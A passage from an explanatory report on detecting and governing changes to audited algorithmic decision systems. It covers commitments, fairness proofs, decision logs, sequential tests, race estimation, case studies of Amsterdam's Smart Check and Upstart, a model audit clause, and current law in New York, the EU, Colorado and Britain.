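A cryptographic commitment lets a company commit to the contents of a file without revealing them. The company puts the model, the threshold and any surrounding rules into one file, adds a long random number, and runs the file through a hash function, a calculation that turns a file of any size into a short string of characters. It publishes the string on the day of the audit and keeps the file. If the company later has to produce the file, anyone can repeat the calculation and compare the strings. Changing the threshold from 60 to 70 would change the string, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file that produces the same string.

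The random number keeps the contents secret. Without it, anyone could work out a committed threshold by trying all 102 possibilities.

The model and the threshold need to be in the same commitment. If the vendor commits only to the model and each employer chooses a threshold on a settings page, an employer could switch from 60 to 70 and the vendor's string would still match. The commitment also needs to include other rules that affect who gets an interview, such as automatic rejection of applicants without a degree.

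A commitment proves only that the file hasn't changed since the company published the string, not that the file is fair or that the company uses it. A trusted inspector could check whether the company uses it by running the committed file on a random sample of recent applications and comparing the results with what applicants were told. In the bell-curve example with means of 51 and 49, about 14% of applicants score at least 60 but below 70. If the company had raised its threshold from 60 to 70, a sample of 20 applications would have about a 95% chance of including at least one of these applicants, whose result would not match the file's. This works only if the sample comes from a complete record of applications, so the inspector should also compare the record with rejection letters obtained from applicants.

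### Proving fairness without revealing the model

Companies may refuse to let an inspector see a valuable model. A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic method that lets one party show that a statement about secret data is true without revealing the data. In a fairness audit, the statement might be:

> The model and threshold in the committed file, applied to these 2,000 applicants, give women an impact ratio of at least 0.8.

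The auditor can verify the proof without seeing the model. A fairness proof about test applicants doesn't show which system judged anyone else, so a company could also give each applicant a proof that the committed file produced their decision.

*Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits* describes two such systems. One, by Shamsabadi and colleagues (2023), proves that a company trained a decision tree fairly. The other, by Waiwitlikhit and colleagues (2024), allows audits without revealing the model or the data. Franzese and colleagues (2025) came closer to live use with certificates that cover the data a system receives after deployment. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* mentions another system, FairProof (2024), which uses cryptography to ensure that a provider answers faithfully during an audit.

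The main drawbacks are that the company has to produce a proof covering the model's calculations, which takes far more computing than running the model, and has to build the proof system into its own software. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits* says the extra computing may be significant. *Robust ML Auditing* calls the approach intrusive and technically restrictive, and in 2025 described it as still awaiting adoption. A regulator could reasonably start with a sealed copy of the file and a trusted inspector, and require proofs only where secrecy rules that out.

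A valid proof can still support a misleading audit. If the 2,000 applicants were invented, like those with random scores in one of New York's published audits, the proof would still be valid. Certificates based on live data reduce this problem, but they depend on correct records of race and sex, and they can't cover decisions that staff make outside the software. The proof also applies only to the metric in the statement. Someone has to choose that metric before seeing the results, and cryptography can't show whether it measures the harm.

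### Matching the evidence to the doubt

Suppose an employer passed an audit at a threshold of 60, and an investigator suspects one of four problems. The table shows which evidence would reveal each one, assuming the answers and records are genuine.

| Suspected problem | Repeating the recorded questions | Code review before launch | Comparing live decisions with the committed file | Fairness proof on test applicants |
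| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The threshold is now 70 | Yes, with questions near 60 | No | Yes, with enough decisions | No |
| The vendor has retrained the model | Only if a recorded answer changes | No | Only if a sampled decision changes | No |
| The test applicants were invented | No | Only if the review covers the data's source | No | No |
| The metric misses the harm | No | Only if the contract lets reviewers question it | No | No |

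An investigator who mainly suspects a threshold change can therefore start with the easiest method, which is to resubmit test applications from the audit and compare the answers. This takes minutes. The audit report should list a few such applications on either side of the threshold, with their scores, the answers and the date, and the auditor should keep the applications private. If the employer won't allow them to be resubmitted, the investigator has to rely on statistical monitoring of its live decisions.

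## Detecting a changed threshold from later decisions

An investigator who can't resubmit test applications can still compare the decisions an employer makes after an audit with those it made before. An employer that wants to catch its own mistakes can do the same by logging every decision and tracking the overall selection rate and the disparity between groups. If either changes, the employer reruns old cases through the live system to find the cause.

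### Logging each decision

For each applicant, the log should record the score, the threshold in force, the model version and the decision. If the audit used a threshold of 60, and the log shows that an applicant with a score of 65 was rejected under a threshold of 70, then the threshold has changed. If staff make the final choice, the log should record their decision separately from the software's recommendation.

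An auditor can infer the threshold from logged scores and decisions even if the log doesn't record it. If everyone who scored 70 or more in March got an interview and nobody with a lower score did, the threshold in March was 70.

Some hospital software already has records of this kind. *Monitoring fairness in machine learning models that predict patient mortality* (2024) describes an intensive-care model whose developers can trace each prediction to the model code, random seeds and training data behind it. They also track fairness metrics and changes in the incoming data.

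The log should store the inputs as they were at the time of each decision, because source records change. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania uses a tool that gives calls about possible child maltreatment a risk score from 1 to 20. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores that call workers saw with scores recalculated later. The two sometimes differed, mainly because a fault in the live database queries had turned some inputs into zeros. But some inputs differed because the county's information, such as who the alleged perpetrator was, had changed as a case developed. Without the original inputs, it is hard to tell whether a difference came from a fault or from an updated record.

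If the operator also publishes a cryptographic commitment to each day's log, nobody can quietly rewrite it later.

### Why the selection rate moves first

A higher threshold lowers everyone's chance of selection, so the change usually shows up quickly in the overall selection rate, even without data on race or sex. Suppose the audited system interviews 50% of applicants, and a new threshold cuts this to 10%. Among the next 30 applicants, the old threshold would produce about 15 interviews and the new one about 3. The chance of six or fewer interviews is below 0.1% under the old threshold and 97% under the new one. British police search results fell by about as much, from 56% to 14%.

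Disparities take much longer to measure. The usual standard is a test with 80% power and a 5% significance level, which is its rate of false alarms when the groups do not differ. If the two groups' selection rates are p₁ and p₂, the number of people needed in each group is about

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)]/(p₁ − p₂)²

The 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², which comes from the chosen error rates. In the earlier bell-curve example, an employer that interviewed the top 10% selected 11.7% of group A and 8.2% of group B. With unrounded selection rates, the formula gives about 1,160 people per group.

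Even that sample shows only that the groups' rates differ, as they did before the change, at 54.0% and 46.0%. The investigator wants to know whether the impact ratio has fallen from 0.85 to 0.70, which would take about 3,950 people per group to detect even if the audit had measured the 0.85 perfectly. The table assumes 100 applicants a week, half from each group.

| Question | Applicants needed | Time needed |
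| --- | --- | --- |
| Has the selection rate fallen from 50% to 10%? | 30 | About 2 days |
| Do the two groups' selection rates differ? | 2,320 | 23 weeks |
| Has the impact ratio fallen from 0.85 to 0.70? | 7,900 | 79 weeks |

In New York, the next annual audit would be due before this employer could answer the question about the impact ratio. If the original audit included a threshold sweep, however, the auditor can look up the disparity at the new threshold as soon as the log shows what that threshold is. This works only if the model and the applicants have not changed.

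Small threshold changes take more decisions to detect. A fall in the selection rate from 50% to 48% takes about 4,900, but it would hardly affect the impact ratio in this example.

A more serious gap in this method is that an operator could lower the threshold for one group and raise it for the other without changing the overall rate. The investigator should therefore also track each group's rate. If both groups' rates started at 50% and moved to 60% and 40%, about 95 people per group would be enough to show the difference.

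The selection rate can also change while the threshold stays the same, as in the earlier recruiting drive example. An alarm is a reason to investigate, and replay is the quickest way to do so.

### Replaying old cases

The auditor replays a case by running the applicant's stored inputs through the live system and comparing the new score and decision with the logged ones. Because the inputs are the same, any difference must come from the system.

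| Result of the replay | Likely cause | What to check next |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same scores, different decisions | The threshold, or a rule applied after it | Whether the changed cases all lie in one band of scores |
| Different scores | The model | Whether the old threshold, applied to the new scores, explains the new decisions |
| No change, but inputs rebuilt from the source records differ from the stored ones | The data feed, or later updates to the records | Which inputs differ, and when the records changed |
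| No change at all, while the live disparity moves | The population, human discretion or chance | Each group's spread of scores, and how often staff overrule the software |

Suppose the auditor reruns 200 old applications and the system now rejects 28 applicants it previously selected for interviews, though no scores have changed. If all 28 scored between 60 and 69, and everyone with a higher score still gets an interview, the threshold has almost certainly moved from 60 to 70. If the 28 have scores from 60 to 95 but none has a degree, the employer has probably added a degree requirement.

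When a model and its threshold may have changed together, the auditor can separate the two changes by applying the old threshold to the new scores. Any mismatch with the actual decisions must come from the threshold or a rule applied after it.

Replaying stored inputs would have missed the Allegheny fault, because the stored zeros would have produced the same wrong scores. To find such a fault, the auditor has to rebuild the inputs from the source records, as the Allegheny recalculation did.

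The replay also has to go through the system that makes live decisions, because a test copy may still have the old threshold. Some systems, including many language models, can give different outputs for the same case. For these, the auditor should replay the cases several times on the day of the audit to measure how much the outputs normally vary.

When replay shows no change, the live disparity may have moved because different people are applying. *Detecting and Monitoring Bias for Subgroups in Breast Cancer Detection AI* (2025) simulated this with a model that detects cancer less reliably in some groups. After 100 batches of scans, the researchers added more patients from two of those groups, including people aged 80 or over. The model's overall sensitivity (its true positive rate) fell below the acceptable range, although nobody had altered the model.

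Staff can also change the outcome. In Allegheny County, workers needed a supervisor's approval to drop a call with a high enough score for the risk of removal from home. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that workers were nevertheless less likely to follow the tool when its score was wrong. Human discretion corrected errors in this case, but staff who overrule software more often for one group than another could also create a disparity. An auditor could find that disparity by comparing recommendations with final decisions, but not through a replay.

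### Checking often without false alarms

If an employer tests a perfectly fair system for disparity every week at the 5% level, using new applicants each time, the chance of at least one false alarm in 52 weeks is 93%. Repeatedly testing the accumulated data has the same problem. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) points out that someone who keeps checking an ordinary significance test is certain to get a positive result eventually.

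Sequential tests avoid this. Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, imagine a gambler who starts with $1 and bets that the system is unfair. The gambler takes applicants in pairs, one from group A and one from group B. Before seeing each pair's results, she chooses a stake λ between −1 and 1. Then

new wealth = old wealth × [1 + λ(Y_A − Y_B)]

where Y is 1 for an interview and 0 for a rejection. At a stake of 0.5, her wealth grows by half if only the applicant from A gets an interview, and halves if only the applicant from B does. It stays the same if both applicants get the same result.

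If the two groups have the same chance of an interview, the gambler can't make money on average, however she chooses her stakes. If she starts with $1, a theorem called Ville's inequality limits the chance that her wealth ever reaches $20 to one in 20. The auditor can therefore check after every pair, stop as soon as the wealth reaches $20, and still have at most a 5% chance of a false alarm over the whole life of the system. At a constant stake of 0.5, eight pairs in a row in which only the applicant from A got an interview would bring the gambler to $25.63. In practice, the method adjusts the stake based on earlier pairs.

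The waiting time grows roughly with the inverse square of the gap, so halving the gap makes detection take about four times as long. For selection rates of 11.7% and 8.2%, a gambler who already knew the best stake would need about 900 pairs on average, and one who had to learn it would need more. The advantage over a fixed sample is therefore that an auditor can check the results at any time and stop early when the gap is large.

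Chugg and colleagues compared the betting test with repeated conventional tests on data about credit defaults, the US census and health insurance. Without correction for repetition, the conventional tests sometimes had false alarm rates above 50%. Halving the significance level after every batch prevented most of the false alarms but made the tests slow. The betting test almost always detected unfairness soonest for a given rate of false alarms, and its false alarm rate stayed within the guaranteed limit. The guarantee also held when the researchers replaced a fair model with an unfair one after 400 steps.

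Most operators have some disparity when they pass an audit, so a test for exact equality would eventually flag nearly all of them. Chugg and colleagues offer a version that allows a gap of a set number of percentage points, but it could miss a threshold change. In the bell-curve example, the gap in points shrinks as the impact ratio falls, so a monitor set to allow the audited gap of 8 points would record an improvement.

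The auditor can adapt the bet to the four-fifths rule by replacing Y_A − Y_B with 0.8Y_A − Y_B and keeping the stake between 0 and 1. This bet makes money on average only if B's impact ratio is below 0.8. At the example's ratio of 0.70, detection would take about 6,600 pairs even with the best stake.

Other sequential tests also need many more decisions when a model's gap is close to the allowed limit. Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris (2026), in *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access*, audited models that predict whether people earn more than $50,000, allowing a gap of 5 points between men and women. For a model with a 17-point gap, the test reached the right verdict in all 20 runs, after 191 decisions on average. For a model with a 9-point gap, the average was 2,349 decisions, and a quarter of the runs reached no verdict within the maximum of 4,000. The test's stopping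 limits are rules of thumb and don't carry the betting test's guarantee on false alarms.

Zhou and colleagues use betting to test whether any sizeable subgroup gets results below a set standard. The auditor can choose each case after seeing the previous results, and has sometimes reached a conclusion after only 20 cases. The method suits an investigator with a hunch about a group, but the investigator can't estimate the average disparity from cases chosen because they look suspicious.

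For a dashboard, an interval around the current disparity may be more useful than an alarm. *Monitoring of Static Fairness* (2025) develops intervals that are likely to all contain the true disparity, across every step. An employer that checks every week needs these wider intervals, because at least one ordinary 95% interval will probably miss the true disparity over a year.

Commercial monitoring often judges each period separately. Amazon's SageMaker Clarify recalculates bias metrics for each scheduled window of live data and sends an alert if the window's confidence interval falls outside an allowed range, according to *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026). Judging windows separately can miss a small, lasting change. The paper's monitor instead uses a cumulative sum (CUSUM), which adds up small excesses from one window to the next.

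Suppose an employer normally interviews 50 of its 100 weekly applicants, and the number falls to 42 a week. That is within the normal weekly range of 40 to 60, so a check of each week on its own would not flag it. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart might subtract 2.5 from each week's shortfall and add the result, here 5.5, to a running total that never goes below zero. With the alarm set at 20, it would go off in the fourth week. At these settings, an unchanged system would set off a false alarm about once every six years.

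A higher alarm level means fewer false alarms but slower detection, so an operator should report both the false alarm rate and the detection delay. *KAISEN* (2026) reports both for fairness gaps between groups of patients, but describes its monitor as an initial probe, not a validated clinical tool.

### When nobody knows who belongs to which group

Employers often don't know applicants' race, and US law restricts when lenders can collect it. An outsider may have only names and addresses. The usual solution is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which uses a person's surname and place of residence to estimate the probability that they belong to each racial group. New York's hiring rules forbid such estimates in the official audit, but an operator or a researcher could use them for monitoring.

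To estimate a person's race, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG) multiplies each group's share of the population by the share of its members who have the person's surname and the share who live in the person's neighbourhood. It then scales the results so that they add up to one. Suppose black people are 13% of a population and white people are 60%. Suppose also that 0.3% of black people and 0.1% of white people have a particular surname, and that 0.02% of black people and 0.01% of white people live in a particular neighbourhood. Considering only these two groups, a resident of that neighbourhood with that surname would have a 57% chance of being black.

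Even accurate race probabilities can lead to an estimate that understates a disparity. For example, an employer might have two equally large pools of applicants, one 80% black and 20% white, the other 20% black and 80% white. If it interviews 40% of black applicants and 50% of white ones in each pool, the impact ratio is 0.80, and the pools' interview rates are 42% and 48%. The standard method counts each person in the first pool as 0.8 of a black applicant and 0.2 of a white one, and does the reverse in the second. It therefore estimates interview rates of 43.2% for black applicants and 46.8% for white ones, an impact ratio of 0.92.

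McCartan, Fisher and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed*, checked the method against North Carolina voter records, which include self-reported race. Black and white voters' rates of Democratic registration differed by 54.6 percentage points, but the most popular BISG method estimated a gap of only 24.1 points. Assigning each person a single likely race can make the estimate too high or too low.

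McCartan and colleagues' correction brought the estimate to 48.5 points. The correction assumes that surnames don't predict the outcome among people of the same race who live in the same place and are alike in other recorded ways. This is reasonable for party registration but doubtful for hiring, where an employer may react to the name itself. The standard method instead assumes that race doesn't predict the outcome among people with the same name, address and other recorded details. McCartan and colleagues suggest that this may be more plausible when a manager reviews applications on paper. *Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved* (2024) takes another approach, improving the race predictions before estimating the disparity.

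A biased estimate can still be useful for monitoring if its bias stays stable, because a sudden change in the estimate would be a warning. But detecting a gap between races takes more data when the groups being compared mix races. In the example with two pools, the 10-point gap between races appears as a 6-point gap between pools, which takes nearly three times as many applicants to detect.

An outsider can avoid guessing by sending pairs of test applications that differ only in a signal of race or sex, such as the name. Suppose that in 200 pairs, both applicants get an interview in 80 cases and neither does in 90. Only the applicant with a typically white name gets one in 22 cases, and only the applicant with a typically black name does in 8. If names made no difference, a split at least as uneven as 22 to 8 would happen about 1.6% of the time. Comparing the overall interview rates of 51%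 and 44% as if the applications were unrelated would give much weaker evidence, with a probability of about 16%.

Paired tests can miss a changed threshold. If the software ignores names, both applications in a pair get the same score and the same decision at any threshold. The test will show no disparity even if a higher threshold has sharply reduced the selection rate of real black applicants. The tester should therefore include applications of varying strength and submit them again later. If pairs of middling quality got interviews in March and rejections in June, the employer has probably become stricter, though human discretion could also explain the change.

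### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Bias in Smart Check, Amsterdam's system for flagging welfare applications for investigation, changed direction between testing and live use, with no reported change of threshold. Caseworkers in the city decide which applications need investigation, and investigators can then demand bank statements or visit applicants at home. Smart Check was meant to flag fewer applications than caseworkers did while finding more of those with real problems.

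Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that the city trained its model on 3,400 past investigations, using 15 characteristics such as assets and previous benefits. The city left out gender, nationality and age, and avoided postcodes because they could stand in for ethnicity. The model flagged any application with a score above 0.56.

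Lighthouse Reports published several measures of the original model's fairness:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of the whole group wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The city wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly, so it chose to equalise the share of each whole group that the model wrongly flagged. That share was about 1.3 times as high for non-Dutch applicants as for Dutch ones, while their false positive rate was 1.7 times as high. The ratios differ because the false positive rate counts only applicants with nothing to investigate, who made up about 40% of non-Dutch applicants in these data, compared with 53% of Dutch applicants.

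Before the live pilot, the city ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, and staff reviewed those it flagged without consequences for the applicants. The model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The caseworkers had the opposite bias, against women and Dutch nationals.

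The city then reweighted the training data. Among applications that deserved investigation, it gave less weight to those from people with non-Western nationalities and more to those from people with Western ones. Among the other applications, it did the reverse. In tests of the new model, the difference between Western and non-Western applicants almost disappeared.

Lighthouse Reports found that the fix widened the gap between the groups' shares of wrong flags and increased the bias against full-time parents. *Reweighting is not Harmless* (2026) reproduced similar side effects in simulations. It concludes that they don't show up in parity metrics or overall accuracy, and advises developers to compare each group's error rates before and after reweighting.

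In 2023 the city piloted the reweighted model on nearly 1,600 real applications. Lighthouse Reports dates the pilot to June to August, while the city's entry in the public Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, gives April to July. The model was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones. It also led to more investigations and was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications with real problems.

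Monitoring the overall flag rate could have exposed the excess flags early. Caseworkers had flagged about 7% of people, while more than half of the cases in the training data were labelled as worth investigating. If the flag rate had risen from 7% to 15%, for example, about 100 applications would have been enough to show it. Lighthouse Reports concluded that the threshold was too low and that raising it would have easily fixed the excess, but not the bias.

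The reversed bias is harder to explain. Rerunning the 2021–22 applications through the pilot system could have shown whether the model or threshold had changed by mistake. If neither had, the city would have had to check whether different people were applying, or whether investigators judged cases differently once their decisions had consequences. The city admitted that its definition of a case worth investigating was open to interpretation.

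Chance may also have contributed. If, for example, the pilot covered 800 men and 800 women and wrongly flagged 15% of the men, a 22% higher rate for women would have a 95% interval from 2% lower to 52% higher. Detecting such a difference with 80% power would take about 2,000 people of each sex.

Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said the city could not "definitely" say the system didn't discriminate. Some team members wanted another year or so to test and refine it. But Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the project in November 2023. He later said he would have found it hard to justify an algorithm with "enormous bias". The city estimated it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 on a contract with the consulting firm Deloitte.

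Stopping Smart Check was a reasonable response to evidence that it led to more investigations and had no clear benefit. Stopping it also returned applicants to the caseworkers' process, which the city's own analysis had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. The register entry, last changed in September 2025, lists Smart Check as out of use. It still includes the favourable bias analysis from before the pilot but omits the bias found in live use.

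## Deciding when a new audit is required

Even if an investigator proves that an employer raised its threshold the week after an audit, the employer may have broken no rule. Unless a law or contract specifies which settings the audit covers and what happens if the employer changes them, the employer can keep citing the old result. In 2020, the lending company Upstart agreed to two kinds of outside scrutiny, and neither kept up easily with changes to its model.

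### Upstart's monitor and its regulator

Upstart uses machine learning to approve and price loans for banks, based partly on applicants' education. In February 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, reported that borrowers from colleges serving mainly Black or Hispanic students paid more than similar borrowers from other colleges. Upstart disputed this, but stopped grouping colleges by their average admission test scores. It also agreed to repeated testing by the law firm Relman Colfax under the NAACP Legal Defense Fund's *Auditing Agreement* (2020).

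The agreement called for a report every four months but didn't require Upstart to give notice before changing its model. Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024), the last of four public reports, says that the monitor found a significant gap in approval rates for Black applicants, then identified an alternative model that would probably have narrowed it. But Upstart updated its model before the monitor finished the analysis, so the monitor could only recommend using the same method on later versions. Upstart strengthened the tests it runs before every update and agreed to look for a fairer model whenever a gap is statistically significant and a group's impact ratio is below 0.90.

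The federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB, 2020) promised not to act against Upstart for three years over alleged discrimination by its model, on condition that Upstart reported significant changes before making them. In April 2022 Upstart said it wanted to add many new variables, and the CFPB wanted time to evaluate them. Upstart then asked to end the arrangement early so that it could respond promptly to the market, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB issues order terminating Upstart no-action letter* (2022). The CFPB agreed that June, which also ended Upstart's duty to give notice.

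The published conditions set no deadline for the CFPB's review. They also gave Upstart no list of changes it could make without one.

### How much accuracy a fairer model may cost

The legal test for a less discriminatory alternative is whether it serves the business as well as the existing model. Upstart and its monitor never agreed on how accurate a fairer model must be to meet that test.

Suppose the existing model scores 80.0 out of 100 for accuracy, with a margin of error of 1 point, and a fairer model scores 79.6. The monitor would accept the fairer model because 79.6 is within the existing model's likely range, 79 to 81. Upstart would compare the two models directly. Because both models are tested on the same borrowers, much of the random error cancels out, and the 0.4-point difference might have a margin of error of only 0.1 points. Upstart would conclude that the fairer model really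 is less accurate and reject it.

Upstart's method better tests whether accuracy differs at all, but a real difference can be too small to matter to a lender. The monitor's method also has a weakness if its range reflects only sampling error. With 100 times as many borrowers, the range would shrink to 79.9 to 80.1 and the fairer model would fail, even though it would cost the lender the same as before.

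A limit fixed in advance avoids both problems. Relman Colfax describes lenders that set such a limit, sometimes at the drop in performance they already tolerate before rebuilding a model. A lender that accepts a 5% deterioration in ordinary use can hardly reject a fairer model over a smaller drop. Upstart answered that it depends on banks and investors who are very sensitive to accuracy. The monitor found mixed evidence on the business effects and conceded that a court might side with Upstart. But the monitor warned that if a fairer model must match the old one's performance exactly, lenders will rarely adopt one, and testing may become "window-dressing".

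The agreement gave the other parties little leverage in this dispute. They had agreed not to sue to enforce it, so their main remedy for a breach was to end it. An agreement that requires new tests should therefore also specify what the operator must do when a test goes badly.

### A model clause

The threshold sweep described earlier, in which the system passed only from 48 to 52, gives an employer and its auditor a range to write into a contract. A clause based on it could read:

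This audit covers model version 3.2, with one threshold between 48 and 52 for all applicants. Only the head of recruitment may change the threshold, and a log must record the time, the old and new settings, and the reason. The employer may use any threshold from 48 to 52 and must tell the auditor of a change within five working days. Any other threshold, a new model version, or a new rule that affects who gets an interview must pass a new test before use. The auditor must report within 10 working days on a threshold and 30 on anything else. In an emergency, the employer may use a new threshold for up to 14 days before it passes a test, provided it has not already failed one. The employer must tell the auditor within one working day and, if the threshold does not pass, must restore the old one and reconsider everyone whom the old one would have selected. The auditor and the regulator may read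 the whole log at any time, and the employer must publish the current threshold and the audited range. The audit expires after one year, or sooner if monitoring shows a disparity outside the agreed tolerance. The employer may not describe decisions made outside these terms as audited.

The employer also needs its vendor to promise to report model updates, because it can't report an update it doesn't know about. *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) advises employers to write change notifications into vendor contracts.

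The table shows how the clause would treat three changes from a threshold of 50, where group B's impact ratio is 0.85.

| New threshold and reason | Impact ratio for B | Sweep verdict | What the employer must do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 52, because applications have risen slightly | 0.83 | Pass | Log the change and tell the auditor within five working days |
| 63, to interview only the top 10% | 0.70 | Fail | Keep the old threshold unless a new test passes |
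| 44, because a hospital urgently needs nurses | 0.91 | Insufficient data | Tell the auditor within one working day, and return to 50 after 14 days unless a test passes |

The clause measures every change against the audited range, so an employer can't avoid a new audit by raising the threshold to 63 two points at a time. An employer that can interview only 10% of applicants could keep the threshold at 52 and choose interviewees at random from the 42% who pass. The expected impact ratio would stay at 0.83, but the employer would no longer benefit from the tool's ranking of those applicants.

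### When the rule delays a fairer change

The main objection to rules like these is that they can reverse a change that reduces rejections in both groups, as the hospital's case shows. Lowering the threshold from 50 to 44 raises group B's selection rate from 46% to 69%, and everyone who would have passed before still passes. But B's rejection rate is now about 1.27 times A's, above the agreed limit of 1.25. The auditor would need about 52,000 applicants from each group to establish that the true ratio is above the limit. No hospital will have that many within 14 days, so the clause would send this one back to the threshold of 50.

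The parties could fix this by approving some threshold changes in advance, in one direction only. An employer might be free to lower its threshold until the next yearly audit, as long as the impact ratio doesn't fall. For a system that flags people for investigation, the operator might be free to raise the threshold instead. Under such a rule, British police chiefs could still have raised their face-matching threshold at once, but they would have had to run a test and consult the regulator before returning it to its earlier setting. Missing more suspects also harms people, so a one-way rule for policing needs a limit on how far the threshold can be raised.

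Approved ranges therefore avoid most of the delay when only the threshold changes. They don't help with a change like Upstart's new variables, because a score of 50 may not mean the same thing under a new model. For model updates, the parties can agree on a test instead of a range. The operator would run the test before each release, and the auditor would have a fixed time to check the results. Upstart came close to this by running its own tests before updates, but it kept control of the standard for accepting a fairer model.

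### What the law requires now

No such clause is standard in law. The table shows how four sets of rules, as they stand in December 2026, apply to an operator that moves its threshold well outside the range an auditor tested.

| Rules | When they apply | What the change triggers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New York City's Local Law 144 | Now | Nothing until the next yearly audit |
| EU AI Act, for hiring, credit and policing | From 2 December 2027 | A new assessment, if the change was unplanned and affects compliance |
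| Colorado's SB 26-189 | From 1 January 2027, unless a lawsuit delays it | No new impact assessment |
| UK proposals for police biometrics | After new legislation | Not yet settled |

New York City bars employers from using a tool more than a year after its last audit, and its rules set no other trigger for a new audit. An employee could argue that a retrained model is a different tool and needs its own audit, but the law doesn't define when a changed tool becomes a new one. The argument is weaker for a changed threshold, which doesn't even affect the median-based figures required for scoring tools.

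The city could enforce the range by treating use outside it as use without an audit. Each day of unaudited use is already a separate violation, with a penalty of up to $500 for the first and $1,500 for each later one. An employer that spent 100 days outside its range could then owe up to $149,000.

The EU AI Act comes closest to the model clause. As adopted in 2024, it requires a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification", which includes a change that the provider didn't plan for in its first assessment and that affects compliance with the Act. A vendor that documents a range of thresholds in that assessment can therefore argue that changing the threshold within that range is not a substantial modification. An employer that itself makes a substantial modification takes on the provider's duties. Providers must also collect and analyse data on how their systems perform after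 launch, which the Act calls post-market monitoring.

These rules have gaps. The Act sets no minimum impact ratio, so a vendor could dispute that a wider disparity affects compliance. Providers of hiring and credit systems usually carry out the assessment themselves. An amending regulation also delayed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those for employment, credit and law enforcement, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, the National Law Review reports. The regulation came into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

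Colorado's 2024 AI law would have required an impact assessment every year and within 90 days of an intentional and substantial modification, but the state replaced it in May 2026, before it took effect. ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* explains that the new law drops the annual assessments but still requires disclosure and record-keeping, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. People who receive an adverse decision can ask for human review, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology*. Those reviews and records could help an investigator discover a changed threshold after it has affected people. The law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, though Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) notes that a legal challenge by the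 AI company xAI could delay it.

In Britain, the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026) proposes an independent body with powers to monitor compliance and enforce standards. The government published the plans on 4 November 2026 and still has to legislate. The body could close the gap that let police chiefs reverse their threshold without telling the data protection regulator, but only if its standards require forces to report their settings.

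### Finding out whether anyone complies

Even New York City's simple yearly deadline has been hard to enforce. In a December 2025 review, the New York State Comptroller judged the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 ineffective. DCWP, the department responsible, had checked 32 companies' published audits and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

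The 17 are potential violations, not proven ones, and one company may account for several. They still suggest that the department's checks missed a lot. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, add that the department didn't routinely monitor whether employers renewed their audits each year. They write for DCI Consulting, which sells such audits and so benefits from stricter enforcement.

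The department relied mainly on complaints, but 75% of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer accused of the violation. Better call handling would do little to expose changed thresholds. Rejected applicants see neither their scores nor the threshold, so an inspector has to look for the changes.

The department replied that it had limited resources and no evidence of widespread non-compliance. It fully accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations and part of another, and promised to monitor the yearly deadline and make more use of interviews, demonstrations of tools and system documents. Those methods could reveal a threshold, which a published summary doesn't have to mention. But the department refused to set up a process for finding violations without waiting for complaints, or to investigate all the potential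 violations the Comptroller had found.

### Who pays the auditor

Upstart paid its monitor, as Meta and pymetrics paid for their reviews, but under the agreement the fee couldn't depend on the monitor's findings. Upstart could dismiss the monitor only for good cause, stated in writing. All the parties had to agree on a replacement, and any time without a monitor extended the agreement by the same amount. The monitor had the final say on disputed parts of its reports.

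But Upstart's funding still limited the work. The agreement capped total costs at $1.75 million, and if first-year costs passed $600,000, the parties had to negotiate savings, which could include fewer reports. The public reports couldn't include Upstart's specific test results. The two advocacy groups also agreed that, while the agreement lasted, they would not sue Upstart over lending discrimination or disparage its arrangement with the CFPB.

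New York's rules offer less protection. They bar employment and financial ties but otherwise let the employer or vendor choose the auditor, and the city keeps no list of approved auditors. The rules allow a company that dislikes this year's result to hire a different auditor next year. The Comptroller's staff identified auditor independence as one of the problems in the published audits.

A rule that triggers new tests creates another conflict of interest. An auditor paid for each test earns more by declaring that a change needs one, while an auditor worried about losing the client may overlook the change. A fixed yearly fee that covers a reasonable number of tests would reduce the first problem, and protection from dismissal would reduce the second. A stronger arrangement would have companies pay the regulator, which would choose the auditor and set the fee. The regulator would need enough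 staff to run the scheme, so the companies' payments would have to cover its costs as well as the auditor's.
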